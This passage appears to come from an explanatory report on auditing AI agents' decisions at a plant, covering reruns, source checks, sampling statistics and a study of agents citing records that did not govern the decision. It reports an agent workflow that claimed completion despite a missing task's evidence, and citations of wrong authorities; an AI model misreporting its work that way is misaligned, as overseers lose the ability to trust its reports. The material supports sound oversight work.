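The auditor next checks that the recorded provider and validation were correct on 3 March, the day of the decision. The plant's register of trusted sources may have changed since then, so a "validated" entry seen in August is little help if someone added it in June. The auditor could ask the standards body whether the fourth edition was in force in March, and ask the database company for evidence that it had compared the 200°C limit with the maker's data sheet by then.

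The gasket decision fails here because the anonymous web page is the only source for the claim about the solvent. The log may be accurate and complete, so the fault lies in the plant's rules, which let an agent approve a part on that evidence.

The auditor then reruns the decision from the saved inputs, using the same model version, settings and instructions, while the agent is disconnected from the plant's real systems. The PCAOB calls a similar procedure reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats work the company's staff did. The auditor should run the test or at least control it, because the plant could otherwise repeat it until it got the answer it wanted. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the auditor can still report on the sources but cannot confirm that they would have led this agent to approve the part.

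Finally, the auditor reruns the decision several times and compares the results with the original. Here is how an auditor might interpret three invented results from 20 reruns.

| Approvals | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | The recorded inputs are enough to produce the approval |
| 11 of 20 | The decision was close to a coin toss, and the plant should have had an engineer check it |
| 1 of 20 | The record probably lacks an input, such as a stored memory, or the original approval was a rare outcome |

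Even 20 approvals out of 20 would not show whether the gasket was suitable or which source caused the approval. The auditor would need the influence tests to identify the source.

### When the action is right but the authority is wrong

An auditor who compares only outcomes can also miss a problem in a decision that turned out well. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, warns that an agent can choose the right action while relying on a draft or an expired waiver. The next time, the draft might differ from the policy in force.

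Salas tested this with five invented workplace scenarios and 13 company records. In three scenarios, one policy in force governed the decision. No record governed the other two, which were a harmless change to an internal tool's visual theme and a high-impact proposal involving biometrics. The records also included drafts, expired waivers, research notes and exceptions for other situations. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, handled each scenario three times. In the direct version, it received up to four records from a search, chose an action and cited its authority. Two other versions added a separate step to decide which records applied. One used this step every time, and the other used it only when the model flagged a need for guidance.

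| Result over 15 runs | Direct search | Extra step when flagged | Extra step every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the expected action | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Cited a record that did not govern the decision | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Model calls, excluding shared planning | 15 | 21 | 26 |

An audit that checked only outcomes would have given all three versions a perfect score. The direct version made its six errors in the two scenarios that no record governed. For the theme change, it cited a public branding standard and an exception for internal tools, and for the biometric proposal, it cited a research note. Salas had told the model to reject research notes and narrow exceptions. None of the six errors involved a draft or an expired waiver, so the experiment supports the general warning but not those examples.

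The extra step explains only part of the clean result in the middle column. In that version, the model never flagged the theme change, so it did not search for records and could not cite any wrongly, which accounts for three of the six errors avoided. When the step ran every time, the model still accepted an irrelevant exception in two runs.

The experiment also measured only which records were cited, not whether they influenced the action, so the six errors do not show that the wrong records determined any action. An auditor would still want to know about these errors, because a person who relied on the citation would consult the wrong authority.

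Salas also tested a software layer called MATRIX, which records the policies, facts and evidence that each piece of work depends on. In one test, an agent had to complete six tasks to take on a new vendor, and the evidence for one task was missing. Without the layer, the workflow reported that it was complete in all three runs, although the model had reviewed its plan beforehand. MATRIX kept the unfinished task open each time.

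In another test, a privacy policy changed after the agent had done the work. MATRIX used its recorded links to repeat only the affected task, for a total of three repeats over three runs. A workflow without links repeated every task, for a total of 18 repeats. If the supplier corrected its 200°C limit, the plant could use the same kind of links to find the decisions that had used the old figure.

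The results were much worse when Salas tried a completeness rule on 30 sets of documents prepared separately from the rule. Reviewers judged 23 sets incomplete and seven complete, but the rule rejected all 30. A plant that automates its completeness check could have the same problem with records from a new site or a new kind of task. It should test the check on complete records as well as incomplete ones, because a check that rejects everything would pass a test that used only incomplete records.

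Salas wrote the main scenarios, and repeating a scenario three times tests only how stable the model is. Separate AI sessions, not people, reviewed the 30 sets, so the study does not show whether an engineer could rebuild an agent's decision from a log, or how long it would take. Salas recommends a study in which people who did not design the system write the task and review the results.

### How many decisions to test

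An auditor who wants to know how often the plant's records fail needs a random sample. Suppose that 5% of all decisions fail the reconstruction test. The chance that one randomly chosen decision passes is then 0.95, and the chance that 59 all pass is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If 5% of all decisions failed, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 59 would be just under 5%. An auditor who tests 59 decisions and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all decisions fail. With 58 decisions the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports the statement. One failure among the 59 raises the limit to about 8%. To keep the limit at 5%, the auditor would have needed to test 93 decisions and find no more than one failure.

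The calculation assumes that the auditor samples from all the decisions, which is another reason to check the log against an independent list. The result also applies only to the population as a whole, not to each part of it. If the plant switched to a new model late in the year and that model made a tenth of the decisions, only about six of the 59 would come from it. If all six passed, the auditor could conclude only that fewer than about 39% of the new model's decisions fail.

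A sample of 59 is poor at finding rare failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 59 decisions include at least one failure | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

Suppose the plant's agent makes 100,000 decisions a year and 100 of them approve a part that could cause a dangerous leak. A random sample of 59 decisions would probably include none of those 100. Counting errors in the sample also gives a misplaced label the same weight as a dangerous gasket. CMS would face the same limits if it used random samples to audit its vendors' decisions on Medicare treatment requests.

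AS 1105 describes two alternatives to sampling that work better for serious errors. Auditors can select specific items that are unusual, are particularly risky or have a history of error. They cannot project the results to the other decisions, so they could not use a failed gasket decision to estimate how many others fail. Auditors can also test every item, which the PCAOB considers suitable when they can automate the procedure effectively.

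Rerunning every decision 20 times would take a lot of computing, but software could compare every fingerprint and look up every source in the plant's register with little. An engineer could then examine each approval in which an important claim had no validated source. If the log recorded the web page correctly, this search would find the gasket decision every time. A random sample of 59 from 100,000 decisions would have about a 0.06% chance of including it.
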